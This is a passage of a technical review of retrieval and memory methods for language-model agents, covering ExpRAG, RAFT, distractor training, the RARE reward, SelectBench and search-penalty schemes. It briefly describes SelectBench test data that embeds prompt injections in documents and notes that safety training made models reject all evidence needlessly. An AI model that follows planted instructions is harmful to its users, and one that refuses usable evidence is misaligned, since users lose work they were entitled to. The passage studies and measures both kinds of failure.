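On average, agents with any kind of memory did better than agents with none, despite the paper's title. Agents with stored rules did worse only when compared with agents that stored attempts alone. The one clear exception was Llama-4-Scout in ScienceWorld, where storing both attempts and rules lowered the success rate from 9.4% to 7.2%.

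In a more controlled test, the agent wrote the same kinds of guidance but stored it for later tasks instead of discarding it. Llama-4-Scout's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its rate with no memory, 29.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. In WebShop, the two models lost 12.3 and 6.7 points.

This experiment is good evidence that reusing stored guidance can do harm, but it does not show that errors reproduce. An agent that discards its guidance still stores the attempts it made under that guidance, so an old error can still enter new guidance. The experiment removed propagation but left a way for errors to reproduce, and most of the improvement may have come from removing propagation.

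### ExpRAG: storing and retrieving whole attempts

Ferraz and colleagues built ExpRAG, which also stores whole attempts and no rules. They also trained the agent to use what it retrieves, a step missing from the other studies.

The attempts in the main experiments come from a scripted expert supplied with each environment. The agent's instructions list the retrieved successes and failures under separate headings. When the system searches again during a task, the newly retrieved attempts replace the earlier ones.

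Retrieval greatly improved Ministral 3-8B even without training. With four retrieved attempts in the model's instructions, success rose from 4.5% to 64.2% in ALFWorld and from 10.4% to 35.2% in ScienceWorld, though the first two attempts produced nearly all of the ScienceWorld gain. Searching again at every step had mixed effects. It lowered success on the harder ALFWorld tasks from 65.0% to 55.7% when the agent retrieved four attempts from the full collection. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the agent's later decisions become less stable because its past actions remain in context after the attempts that prompted them are removed.

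### Why the hard tasks are the better test

On the standard ALFWorld test, Qwen 2.5-7B succeeds on 29.9% of tasks without retrieval or fine-tuning, 83.6% with retrieval, and 94.1% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces the actions in successful expert attempts. On these figures, retrieval looks like a weaker substitute for training.

However, the standard test contains the same six types of task as the training data, so a fine-tuned agent can do well by repeating a routine it has practised. This one beat the scripted expert, which scores 89.6%. Ferraz and colleagues also suspect that Qwen 2.5-7B saw ALFWorld or something close to it before their experiment. Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, a related model of the same size, succeeds on only 5.2% of the tasks without help.

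They therefore divided the task types into easy ones for training and hard ones for testing. In ALFWorld, the easy types are putting an object somewhere, cleaning an object before putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard types are heating an object, cooling one, and placing two. In ScienceWorld, the easy types include boiling and melting substances, and the hard types include plant genetics and electrical conductivity. An agent can succeed on the hard types only if it adapts what it has learned or uses what it retrieves.

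### Fine-tuning with retrieved attempts in the context

Ferraz and colleagues compared retrieval alone, fine-tuning alone, and two ways of combining them. In one, they fine-tuned the agent normally and added retrieval only for the test. In the other, each training example also had two retrieved attempts in its context. The table gives success rates on the hard tasks in percent:

| Environment and model | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Retrieval added after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with retrieved attempts |
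|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| ScienceWorld, Ministral 3-8B | 18.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B | 6.2 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
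| ScienceWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

Fine-tuning alone transferred poorly to harder tasks. After training on the easy ALFWorld tasks, Ministral 3-8B solved 98.6% of them but only 34.4% of the hard ones. On the hard ALFWorld tasks, all four models did better with retrieval alone than with fine-tuning alone.

The difference between the last two columns shows what training with retrieved attempts adds, because both agents could retrieve the same attempts during the test. In ALFWorld, this training added about 20 to 23 points for three models and 70 for Gemma 3-4B. The gains in ScienceWorld were smaller, at 14 points for Ministral 3-8B, 17 for Qwen 2.5-7B-1M and 6 for Qwen 2.5-7B, and Gemma 3-4B did not improve. Small differences, such as the 6 points for Qwen 2.5-7B, could be chance because there were only 61 hard tasks in ALFWorld and 64 in ScienceWorld.

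The model had not trained on the hard ALFWorld task types, but its memory held 1,805 expert attempts at them. Those attempts could instead be used for training. Qwen 2.5-7B scored 94.1% on the standard test after ordinary fine-tuning on the standard training data, while the version that trained on the easy types and retrieved attempts at the hard ones would score about 87% on the same mix of tasks. Retrieval has the advantage that an agent can use new attempts immediately, without further training. However, the agent needs the collection whenever it works, unlike agents that use retrieved steps only during reinforcement learning or memory only to explore.

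### Sparse, mismatched and failed attempts

Ferraz and colleagues also tested poorer collections of past attempts, since an agent may not have a large set of expert attempts at the right kind of task. The table compares two versions of Ministral 3-8B on the hard tasks, averaged over three runs. The researchers fine-tuned the "ordinary" version without retrieval and the "retrieval-trained" version with retrieved attempts in the context. Both could retrieve during the test.

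| Attempts in memory | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, retrieval-trained | ScienceWorld, ordinary | ScienceWorld, retrieval-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, hard types | 68.3 | 91.8 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Expert, five per hard type | 50.8 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| By a larger model, hard types | 65.6 | 90.2 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| Expert, easy types only | 29.5 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| First tries at the test tasks | 31.1 | 60.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
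| None | 31.1 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

The retrieval-trained agent got most of the benefit of the full 1,805 attempts from five per type, or 15 in total for ALFWorld. Attempts by Qwen2.5-70B, a larger model, worked almost as well there as the expert's.

Training with retrieved attempts can also leave an agent dependent on them. With an empty memory, the retrieval-trained agent solved 3.1% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary agent. It also did slightly worse than the ordinary agent when its memory contained only attempts at the easy task types.

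Surprisingly, failed attempts can help an agent trained with retrieval. Ferraz and colleagues stored a first try at each hard test task, made without retrieval, and then let the agent try again. All 61 first tries in ALFWorld had failed, yet retrieving them raised the retrieval-trained agent's success rate from 30.6% to 60.7%. The ordinary agent gained nothing from them. The researchers interpret the improvement as the agent learning from its own mistakes.

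That interpretation may be wrong for two reasons. The first tries seem to come from the untrained model, which solves none of these tasks, rather than from the retrieval-trained agent. That agent solves about 30% of them with an empty memory, so some of its own first tries should have succeeded. A failed attempt at the same task also records what the agent saw in each part of the house. The second try may have gone better because the agent knew where to find things, not because it understood the earlier mistake.

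In ScienceWorld, adding failed attempts to the full set of expert attempts in memory lowered the retrieval-trained agent's success rate from 47.9% to 29.7%, and adding them to the sparse set lowered it from 54.7% to 14.1%. The system retrieves only two attempts at a time, and it probably ranks a failed attempt at the same task above a successful attempt at a similar one.

### What predicts whether a retrieved attempt helps

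The best predictor of whether a retrieved attempt helps in these experiments is whether it involves the same kind of task, which can matter more than whether the attempt succeeded. Only 62.2% of the stored expert attempts at hard ALFWorld tasks succeeded, compared with 97.5% of those at easy tasks. But the retrieval-trained agent solved more than twice as many hard tasks with the hard-task attempts as with the easy-task ones.

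The correctness of stored attempts matters more when the agent cannot tell good attempts from bad ones. ExpRAG labels failed attempts as failures. The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied received stored attempts as examples to follow, and unfiltered errors hurt their performance. No experiment here varies only the labels, so their effect is uncertain, and labels did not prevent the losses in ScienceWorld.

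Including the reasoning in the record also helps. When Arabzadeh and colleagues retrieved pieces of the reasoning instead of only the final written solutions to the old problems, AIME scores rose from 81.7 to 91.7 for GPT-5, from 83.3 to 85.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 68.3 to 80.0 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Which model wrote the reasoning also matters. Traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the same source problems lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's AIME score to 45.0 and GPT-5's score on the science questions from 83.8 to 52.0.

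The layout of a record can decide whether a model benefits from it. Qwen 2.5-7B succeeded on 83.6% of all ALFWorld tasks when given four past attempts in a structured data format, but on only 1.5% when given four in plain text. But Gemma 3-4B did better in ScienceWorld with plain text, so the best layout has to be found separately for each model.

Similarity is a useful guide to relevance, but Xiong and colleagues found that some stored attempts closely matched new tasks and still led to poor results. They had the agents delete any attempt that had a poor record after several uses. When they judged results against known answers, this raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on tasks involving health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on tasks involving network attacks. An attempt's past usefulness therefore helps predict its future usefulness. When a language model judged the results instead, the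 same rule lowered success on the network tasks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

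## Training models to ignore irrelevant or false material

No search program filters out every bad passage, so researchers have also tried to train models to answer correctly despite the ones that get through. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a question with useless passages, and sometimes a useful one, and training raises the probability of the right answer. More recent work uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for finding the useful part of a noisy context or penalize it for repeating the false part.

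### Mixing useful and useless passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, define a robust model as one whose answers improve with relevant passages and don't get worse with irrelevant ones. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on at most 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Questions in two of the datasets need several searches, so those training examples also needed intermediate questions and answers. An older GPT-3 model wrote these without retrieval, and the team kept only those that passed a check, such as containing the known intermediate answers.

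At each step, the team then added one passage. With equal probability it was the top search result, a result ranked about ninth, or the top result for a different question. Whatever the passage, the model learned to write the same correct next step. The table compares this version with two others, and gives average scores over the three question sets:

| Passage supplied in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
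|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | – | – |
| Top result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Random | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |

When given random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored almost as high as a model given no passages (48.4 compared with 48.7). Training only on top results helped as much when the search worked but gave no protection when it failed.

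Some of the protection came from fine-tuning itself, even without passages in the training data. Random passages lowered the untrained model's score by 4.5 points with the best prompt, compared with only 2.7 points for the model fine-tuned without passages. One reason is that untrained models often failed to finish. When given random passages, one prompted model did not reach an answer within five steps on 37% of the questions in one set, usually because it was stuck in a loop.

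Yoran and colleagues also tried filtering passages without training the model. A small second model checked whether the passage supported the answer, and if not, the system used the main model's answer without retrieval. This prevented nearly all the harm from random passages but also discarded useful ones. On one question set, filtering cut the score with top-ranked passages from 53.1 to 39.0.

Recent papers still use variants of the mixing recipe. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the lower half of each list of search results with partly relevant and irrelevant documents, then shuffles the list so that the model can't infer relevance from position. *ARMOR* (2026) uses a language model to paraphrase each useful document five times, which lets the experimenters vary the ratio of useful to useless text.

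### RAFT: quoting the useful passage

A model trained only on final answers gets no guidance on how to find the useful passage. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) provides that guidance by using short reasoning with word-for-word quotations as the training target. Each training example has a question, one useful document and four distractors. In one example, the question is which city houses the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The target quotes one sentence linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi, then concludes "Delhi" without mentioning a passage about a hotel in Jakarta.

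A Llama-2-7B model trained with RAFT scored 35.3% on HotpotQA. The same model fine-tuned on questions and answers alone scored 6.4%, or 4.4% when it was given documents during the test. But the untrained model scored 0.03% with documents, largely because it did not answer in the expected style. These comparisons therefore exaggerate what the model learned about distractors. On two collections of programming documentation, RAFT beat ordinary fine-tuning without documents by 0.3 points or less.

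Removing the reasoning tests the quotations more fairly, although it also removes the rest of the explanation. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 25.6% on HotpotQA and from 74.0% to 59.1% on one of the programming sets, but rose slightly on another. InstructRAG, a later method, has the model write its own explanations of how the right answer follows from noisy documents, then trains it on them. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) uses InstructRAG as a baseline alongside Yoran and colleagues' method.

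Some RAFT training examples leave out the useful document and contain only distractors. The best proportion of examples that include the useful document ranged from 40% to 100% across question sets. The target answer is the same whether or not that document is included, so the recipe as written trains the model to quote a document it cannot see. This suits the intended use, where a company trains a model on the same collection it will later search, because the model can memorize the documents. On the open web, the same habit might produce invented quotations. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on the collections used in training.

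### Training on the most distracting passages

Random passages are easy to dismiss, and a model that has learned to dismiss them may still fall for a near miss. Amiraz and colleagues therefore used their measure of distracting effect to choose training passages. They drew candidates from ordinary search results, from the misleading passages a language model had invented, and from a search designed to avoid the answer. That search subtracts the embedding of the answer a from that of the question q:

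E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

E_Q and E_D are the embedding functions for questions and documents, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. At λ = 2, most passages were too far off topic to distract, and at 0.5 the search returned nearly the same passages as an ordinary search, so the team used 1.

One of their printed cases asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. Applied to this question, the recipe for a training example would work as follows:

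1. Collect candidate passages and discard any that contain or imply "April 2005".
2. Score the rest and keep the most distracting. A true passage about episodes that another company dubbed, which the channel began showing on September 29, 2007, has the maximum score of 1.00 for all seven models tested. An invented passage about Asian broadcasters scores close to zero for most of them, so it would probably drop out.
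3. In half of all examples, combine the four most distracting passages with one that gives the right date. In the other half, use five distracting passages and no useful one.
4. Shuffle the five passages and train the model to answer "April 2005".

The team built 800 such examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on them. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the top five search results, with or without reranking. On a test set that mixed all three kinds of passage list, the larger model reached 49.4% accuracy when trained on hard passages and 47.0% with the better of the two alternatives. For the smaller model, the figures were 42.8% and 40.7%. Training on hard passages also gave the best overall score on the three other question sets, except for the larger model on one of them.

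Separating the three kinds of test list changes the picture. These are the larger model's scores, in percent, on Natural Questions, the source of the training questions:

| Trained on | Search results | Reranked results | Hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| Search results | 54.9 | 54.4 | 39.1 |
| Reranked results | 53.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 |
| Hard passages | 51.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 |

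Training on hard passages gave the best results only when the test passages were also hard. On ordinary search results, it did worse than training on such results, and on reranked results it was barely better than no training. The smaller model showed the same pattern on this question set, but on two others, training on hard passages also helped it with ordinary search results.

Most of the improvement came from questions for which no passage contained the answer. The larger model's accuracy on these rose from 21.0% with the better alternative to 32.0%, while its accuracy on questions with a useful passage fell from 63.2% to 59.8%. So the model had mainly learned to ignore the passages and answer from memory. It had also learned never to abstain, because even the training examples without a useful passage had an answer as their target. A model trained this way may guess when it does not know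 the answer.

### NoisyInstruct and the Rationale-Aware Reward

Lee and colleagues built a much broader training set, NoisyInstruct, to go with the NoisyBench tests described earlier. It covers mathematics, code, science, conversation and safety. Each example has a question and an answer, and may also include a distractor of a kind used in NoisyBench, a hint, or both. A hint is an encyclopedia-style passage that helps with the question without giving the answer.

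In one question, the task is to find a + b + c + d, where y = ax + b and y = cx + d are the two lines through (2, −12) that are tangent to the curve y = x² + 4x + 2. According to the hint, each line must meet the curve exactly once, which gives a quadratic equation for the slope, and only the sum of its two roots matters. The hint does not include the value of that sum, 16, which gives −40 as the answer.

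The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with two forms of reinforcement learning, both using GRPO. The supervised model learned to reproduce the answer together with the helpful reference. The outcome-reward model received credit for a correct answer and valid formatting. A third version also received the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which pays the model for identifying the helpful information. Lee and colleagues describe RARE in words and give no weights. With equal weights, the total reward would be

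R = r_answer + r_format + r_reference

To earn r_reference, the model must write the useful information, copied or paraphrased, between two reference markers. A judge model compares this text with the stored reference and gives 1 if they match and 0 if not. It does not grade individual reasoning steps.

This extra reward helps when every rollout in a group earns the same outcome reward. Suppose all three rollouts in a group, the size used in the experiments, answer −40 with valid formatting, but only one puts the useful part of the hint between the markers. With the outcome reward alone, the model learns nothing from this group. RARE raises that one rollout's reward above the other two, so the advantages become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then favours the rollout that identified its source over those that may have guessed or remembered the answer.

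The judge cannot detect whether the model relied on the text it marked. In one printed answer to a physics question, a RARE-trained model reached −0.7 and then filled the reference section with a repeat of its own calculation. The model had no useful document to cite, because NoisyBench adds only distractors to such questions, but the example shows that marked text can be a justification written after the model has reached its answer.

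The table gives average scores under each kind of noise:

| Model and noise | Untrained | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
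| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine conditions, the outcome reward raised it in eight, and adding RARE gave the best average in all nine. Distractors also misled a smaller share of reasoning chains as training with RARE progressed. Changing the prompt rarely helped, nor did rewriting or organising the context before the model answered.

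The 44.7 in the first row corrects the 55.5 printed by Lee and colleagues, who report a gain of 55%. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores they list is about 44.7, a gain of 25%. Most of RARE's lead over the outcome reward in that row comes from one reasoning test, BBEH-Mini, where RARE scores 33.4 and the outcome reward scores 15.9. If RARE had also scored 15.9 there, its harmonic mean would be 39.4, about one point above the outcome reward's.

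The untrained Qwen scores also differ from the main NoisyBench results. Untrained Qwen3-4B scores 35.7 with random documents in the training experiment but 45.2 in the main results, and its AIME score is 18.7 in the first and 60.0 in the second. The two experiments probably used different settings or versions of the model. The RARE-trained model's 44.7 is no improvement over 45.2. The comparison between training methods is therefore more reliable than the size of any gain over the untrained model.

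### SelectBench: penalizing false text

RARE rewards a model for finding the right source, but the model can still repeat something false from another source. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly penalized models for repeating false material. Their training and test set, SelectBench, combines the evidence for a question with bad text: wrong summaries, facts about things with similar names, outdated claims, unsafe advice about which evidence to use, and text that encourages the model to refuse. Some examples also contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the document and addressed to the model.

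In a pilot test, Qwen3.5-4B used the good evidence and ignored the bad in all 100 cases with outdated text and all 100 with badly formatted text. With unsafe text, it did so in only 30 of 100 cases, rejecting all the evidence in 55 and accepting all of it in 15. The larger Qwen3.5-9B rejected all the evidence in 70 of the unsafe-text cases. Chen and colleagues suspect that safety training causes these blanket rejections.

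They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,170 questions. The model calls a search tool, which returns the same prepared text whatever the query, and then answers. The reward has three levels:

- +1 for a correct and complete answer that adopts no forbidden text
- 0 for a wrong, incomplete or missing answer, or a needless refusal, that adopts no forbidden text
- −1 for adopting forbidden text, following a hidden instruction or failing to search

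A length penalty starts at 768 tokens and reaches −1 at 1,024. It seldom applied to the untrained model, whose outputs averaged 383 tokens.

The reward therefore favors avoiding forbidden text over answering correctly. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one scores +1, three score 0 and four score −1. The mean is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, which gives advantages of 1.98, 0.54 and −0.90 respectively. Training then raises the probability of a wrong answer that avoids the forbidden text (score 0) and lowers that of a right answer that includes it (score −1).

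Chen and colleagues trained one version with a rule that matches phrases and another with a DeepSeek model as judge. The training method, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose rollouts all score the same. They tested every version with the phrase-matching rule on 325 new questions, 275 of which contained an injection:

| Result | Untrained | Rule reward | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|
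| Strict success (correct, nothing forbidden) | 73 (22.46%) | 83 (25.54%) | 86 (26.46%) |
| Correct and complete answer | 276 | 276 | 282 |
| Forbidden text adopted | 236 | 225 | 224 |
| Correct, but forbidden text adopted | 203 | 193 | 196 |
| Hidden instruction followed (of 275) | 14 | 18 | 16 |

The gains in strict success are too small to rule out chance. With the DeepSeek judge, 21 questions went from failure to success and 8 went the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.024. Chen and colleagues made nine comparisons, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine and raises this one to 0.217. For the rule reward, the corrected value was 0.691. They also trained each version only once, so a second run might give a different result.

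Training did not make the model better at resisting hidden instructions, even though 195 of the 1,300 examples in the full training pool were built for that purpose. But the model followed few hidden instructions before training, so there was little room to improve.

Of the untrained model's 276 correct answers, 203 (74%) also counted as adopting forbidden text. Many of these may only mention the text, because the rule searches the whole final turn, including the reasoning, for forbidden phrases. It exempts a phrase only if a negation appears within the four tokens before it or a word such as "false" or "unsupported" follows closely. For example, if "Lyon" is forbidden and the right answer is Paris, reasoning that says "one passage gives Lyon, but two others give Paris" counts as adopting forbidden text, even though the model has weighed the evidence and chosen correctly.

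Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check is conservative, but they don't report how often forbidden text appeared in the visible answer alone. Training on this rule could also discourage the model from discussing doubtful claims at all. Both trained versions wrote about 12 fewer tokens on average, so some of the fall in "adoption" may only be a fall in mentions.

### Why supervised training helps in some studies and hurts in others

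Supervised fine-tuning helped in RAFT and in the studies by Yoran and colleagues and Amiraz and colleagues, but it seriously lowered scores with NoisyInstruct. With random documents, all eleven of Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores fell, including AIME from 60.1 to 38.4. This seems to be more than a failure to learn about noise, which would have left the scores unchanged. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities.

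Llama 2 was an older model that often looped or answered in the wrong style, so supervised training had less to damage, and a few hundred examples of good answers could help a great deal. Lee and colleagues started from reasoning models, whose scores depend on long chains of thought shaped by earlier training. Training such a model to imitate text from another source can disrupt this reasoning. Reinforcement learning is less disruptive because the model learns from its own outputs. Supervised training did the least harm to the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With random documents, its ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3, and its harmonic mean fell only because one score dropped from 1.7 to 1.1.

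The training also differed in scope. As in ExpRAG's fine-tuning, both Yoran and colleagues and Amiraz and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which limits how much of the original model the training can overwrite. Both teams tested on factual questions much like those in training, whereas NoisyBench covers a much wider range of tasks. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the results do not show that supervised training in general cannot teach robustness.

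Elaborate training seems to matter less for stronger models. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) compared training methods across several model families and sizes, and found that the gains from complex methods shrank sharply as models became more capable. Strong models generalized well even when trained on randomly chosen documents. Results from the other studies mostly fit this pattern. RARE raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 6 to 9 points over the untrained model, but raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's by at most 2.8. On two of Amiraz and colleagues' four question sets, hard training put the 3-billion-parameter model about 7 points ahead of the better alternative, while the larger model's lead was never more than 2.6.

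### Whether robustness carries over to new kinds of noise

Robustness carries over to new questions more readily than to new kinds of irrelevant or false text. Amiraz and colleagues' models did better on question sets they had not trained on, but the larger model gained mainly when the passages were selected the same way as in training.

Yoran and colleagues trained on two question sets and tested on two others, both small, with mixed results. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6 with random passages, compared with 29.8 for the version trained without passages. But the untrained model scored 47.4 without retrieval, and with top search results it scored 68.0, compared with 64.7 for the mixture-trained model. That comparison is rough, because the untrained model saw four examples in its prompt and the trained one only one. On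 Fermi, a set of estimation problems, the version trained without passages scored 31.3 with top results, compared with 29.2 for the mixture-trained model.

Most of NoisyInstruct does not test new kinds of distractor. Its makers found little overlap between the training and test questions, but they generated hard negatives for both by the same procedure. The three document tasks provide a harder test than the makers emphasise, because their hard negatives came with the original datasets. With RARE, all three models improved on all three tasks, by between 1.7 and 22.2 points. But RARE's average lead over the outcome reward alone was only 0.3 points on these tasks, and the DeepSeek model did better on all three with the outcome reward alone. Training on noisy contexts seems to have carried over to new kinds of distractor, but these tasks give little sign that rewarding references helped further.

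The models also coped with longer distractors than they had trained on. Training prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens, while most distractors in NoisyBench exceed 12,000. The RARE-trained model also did better on clean questions, perhaps because NoisyInstruct includes examples without distractors.

Outcome rewards probably need noise in the training data to have this effect. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one of which had received extra reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. That version did better on ordinary problems but was less robust to unrelated tasks inserted into the prompt. The study suggests that reinforcement learning teaches a model to work on any task in its prompt, including one it should ignore.

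None of these methods solves the problem of false documents. A model can always safely ignore an irrelevant passage, but a passage that contradicts its memory may be false or may contain newer information. Hard training without a useful passage rewards the model for relying on its memory, and RARE rewards it for finding a reference already marked as helpful in the training set, a label that a search agent doesn't have. The agent may have to search again to tell a false page from an update, and training on one fixed set of passages gives it no practice at this.

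## Training agents to decide when to search

Agents often search when it doesn't help, but they can also stop before finding the evidence they need. The right number of searches depends on what the model can answer without searching and what the search engine can find. The answer keys used in training don't include this information.

### Why rewards for correct answers encourage searching

An outcome reward gives a correct answer from memory the same score as a correct answer after three searches. If every rollout in a GRPO group is right, training doesn't discourage the searches. If some are wrong, the rollouts that searched are more often right, so training reinforces searching in general.

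*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this drift in training with an outcome reward. By step 50, almost no rollouts answered without searching. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about 50% during training. On the test questions, this share averaged only 13% to 16% for models trained the same way. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model searched on every test question, even though it could answer 27.6% of them from memory.

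*Self-RAG* (2023) was an early attempt to train a model to decide when to search. The model learned from supervised examples to write special tokens that trigger retrieval or indicate whether a passage supports the answer. Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning, and the simplest subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each search.

A fixed penalty for each search can train an agent to skip searches it needs. Suppose a correct answer adds a reward of 1, each search subtracts 0.1, and the agent faces a hard question that it answers correctly 20% of the time after three searches and never by guessing. The average reward is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for searching and 0 for guessing immediately, so training favors guessing. If the penalty applies only to correct rollouts, the average reward for searching rises to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and training favors searching.

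GRPO can magnify even a small penalty for searching. Suppose that, of eight correct rollouts, four search once and four don't search. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 0.95 and 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and 1. A penalty of 0.5 would give the same advantages. On easy questions, then, even a very small penalty strongly discourages searching, and the habit may spread to questions that need a search.

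Accuracy suffered in both studies. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply and training collapsed around step 250. Lin and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.05 per search only to correct rollouts. Their Qwen2.5-3B model gave exactly the right answer to 33.2% of questions, compared with 38.1% for Search-R1. When their model didn't search, it was right only 36.1% of the time.

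### SAAS: charging only for unneeded searches

SAAS tests whether the model needs to search before it charges for searching. For each training question:

1. The current model makes eight attempts, four without the search tool and four with it.
2. SAAS sorts the question by the results. If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, the question needs no search. If none of them is right but at least one attempt with search is, the question needs search. Every other question is undetermined.
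3. SAAS counts the unneeded searches in each fully correct attempt. On a question that needs no search, every search is unneeded. On one that needs search, only those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt are. Undetermined questions carry no penalty.
4. GRPO computes advantages separately for the attempts with and without search, and updates the model.

The reward for an attempt is

R = F1 − α × (unneeded searches)

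where F1 measures the overlap in words between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1, and α is the penalty per search. The penalty applies only if F1 is 1.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent answers correctly after three searches. If the question needs no search, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 0.7. If the question needs search and the correct attempt with the fewest searches used two, only one search is unneeded, so the penalty is 0.1 and the reward is 0.9. If the question is undetermined, the reward is 1. A completely wrong answer scores 0 regardless of how many searches the agent made, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early on a hard question.

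Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05 and allowed up to five searches. They turned the penalty on only after accuracy had stopped improving on validation questions, so that the agent could first learn to use the search tool. Without this delay, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. The table compares SAAS with GRPO trained on the F1 reward alone, averaged over seven question sets:

| Model | Accuracy, F1 reward only (%) | Accuracy, SAAS (%) | Searches, F1 reward only | Searches, SAAS |
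|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

SAAS removed between 43% and 67% of the searches and lowered accuracy by about a point. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell mainly on questions that require several facts. It dropped by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but by no more than 0.6 on any of the three simpler question sets. SAAS therefore probably still suppressed some useful searches, though the other two models did not show as clear a pattern.

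One reason may be that four attempts are a noisy test of what a model knows. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time without searching, it has a 35% chance of getting at least two of four attempts right and a 24% chance of getting none right. Whether SAAS treats the question as needing a search then depends on luck. If the model makes a lucky guess after one search, SAAS also counts every search beyond the first in the other correct attempts as unneeded.

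Using the F1 score can also rank a partly correct answer above a fully correct one. A partly correct answer with an F1 of 0.8 receives no penalty, so it scores higher than a fully correct answer that followed five unneeded searches, which gets 0.75.

### AdaSearch: one decision before the first search

AdaSearch trains the decision to search as a separate task. In the first stage, the model practises each question under two instructions, one telling it to answer from memory and one allowing it to search. Both use the same exact-match reward as Search-R1.

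In the second stage, the model answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of these answers contain the reference answer, the question gets the label "yes", meaning the model can answer it alone. Otherwise it gets "no". GRPO then trains the model to reason about whether it knows enough and to output the matching label. In use, the agent first makes this decision and then receives the corresponding instruction. No reward depends on the number of searches, so there is no search penalty to tune.

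| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, exact match (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2 | 36.2 |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1. Its accuracy was about two points lower, less than half the drop caused by the fixed search penalty.

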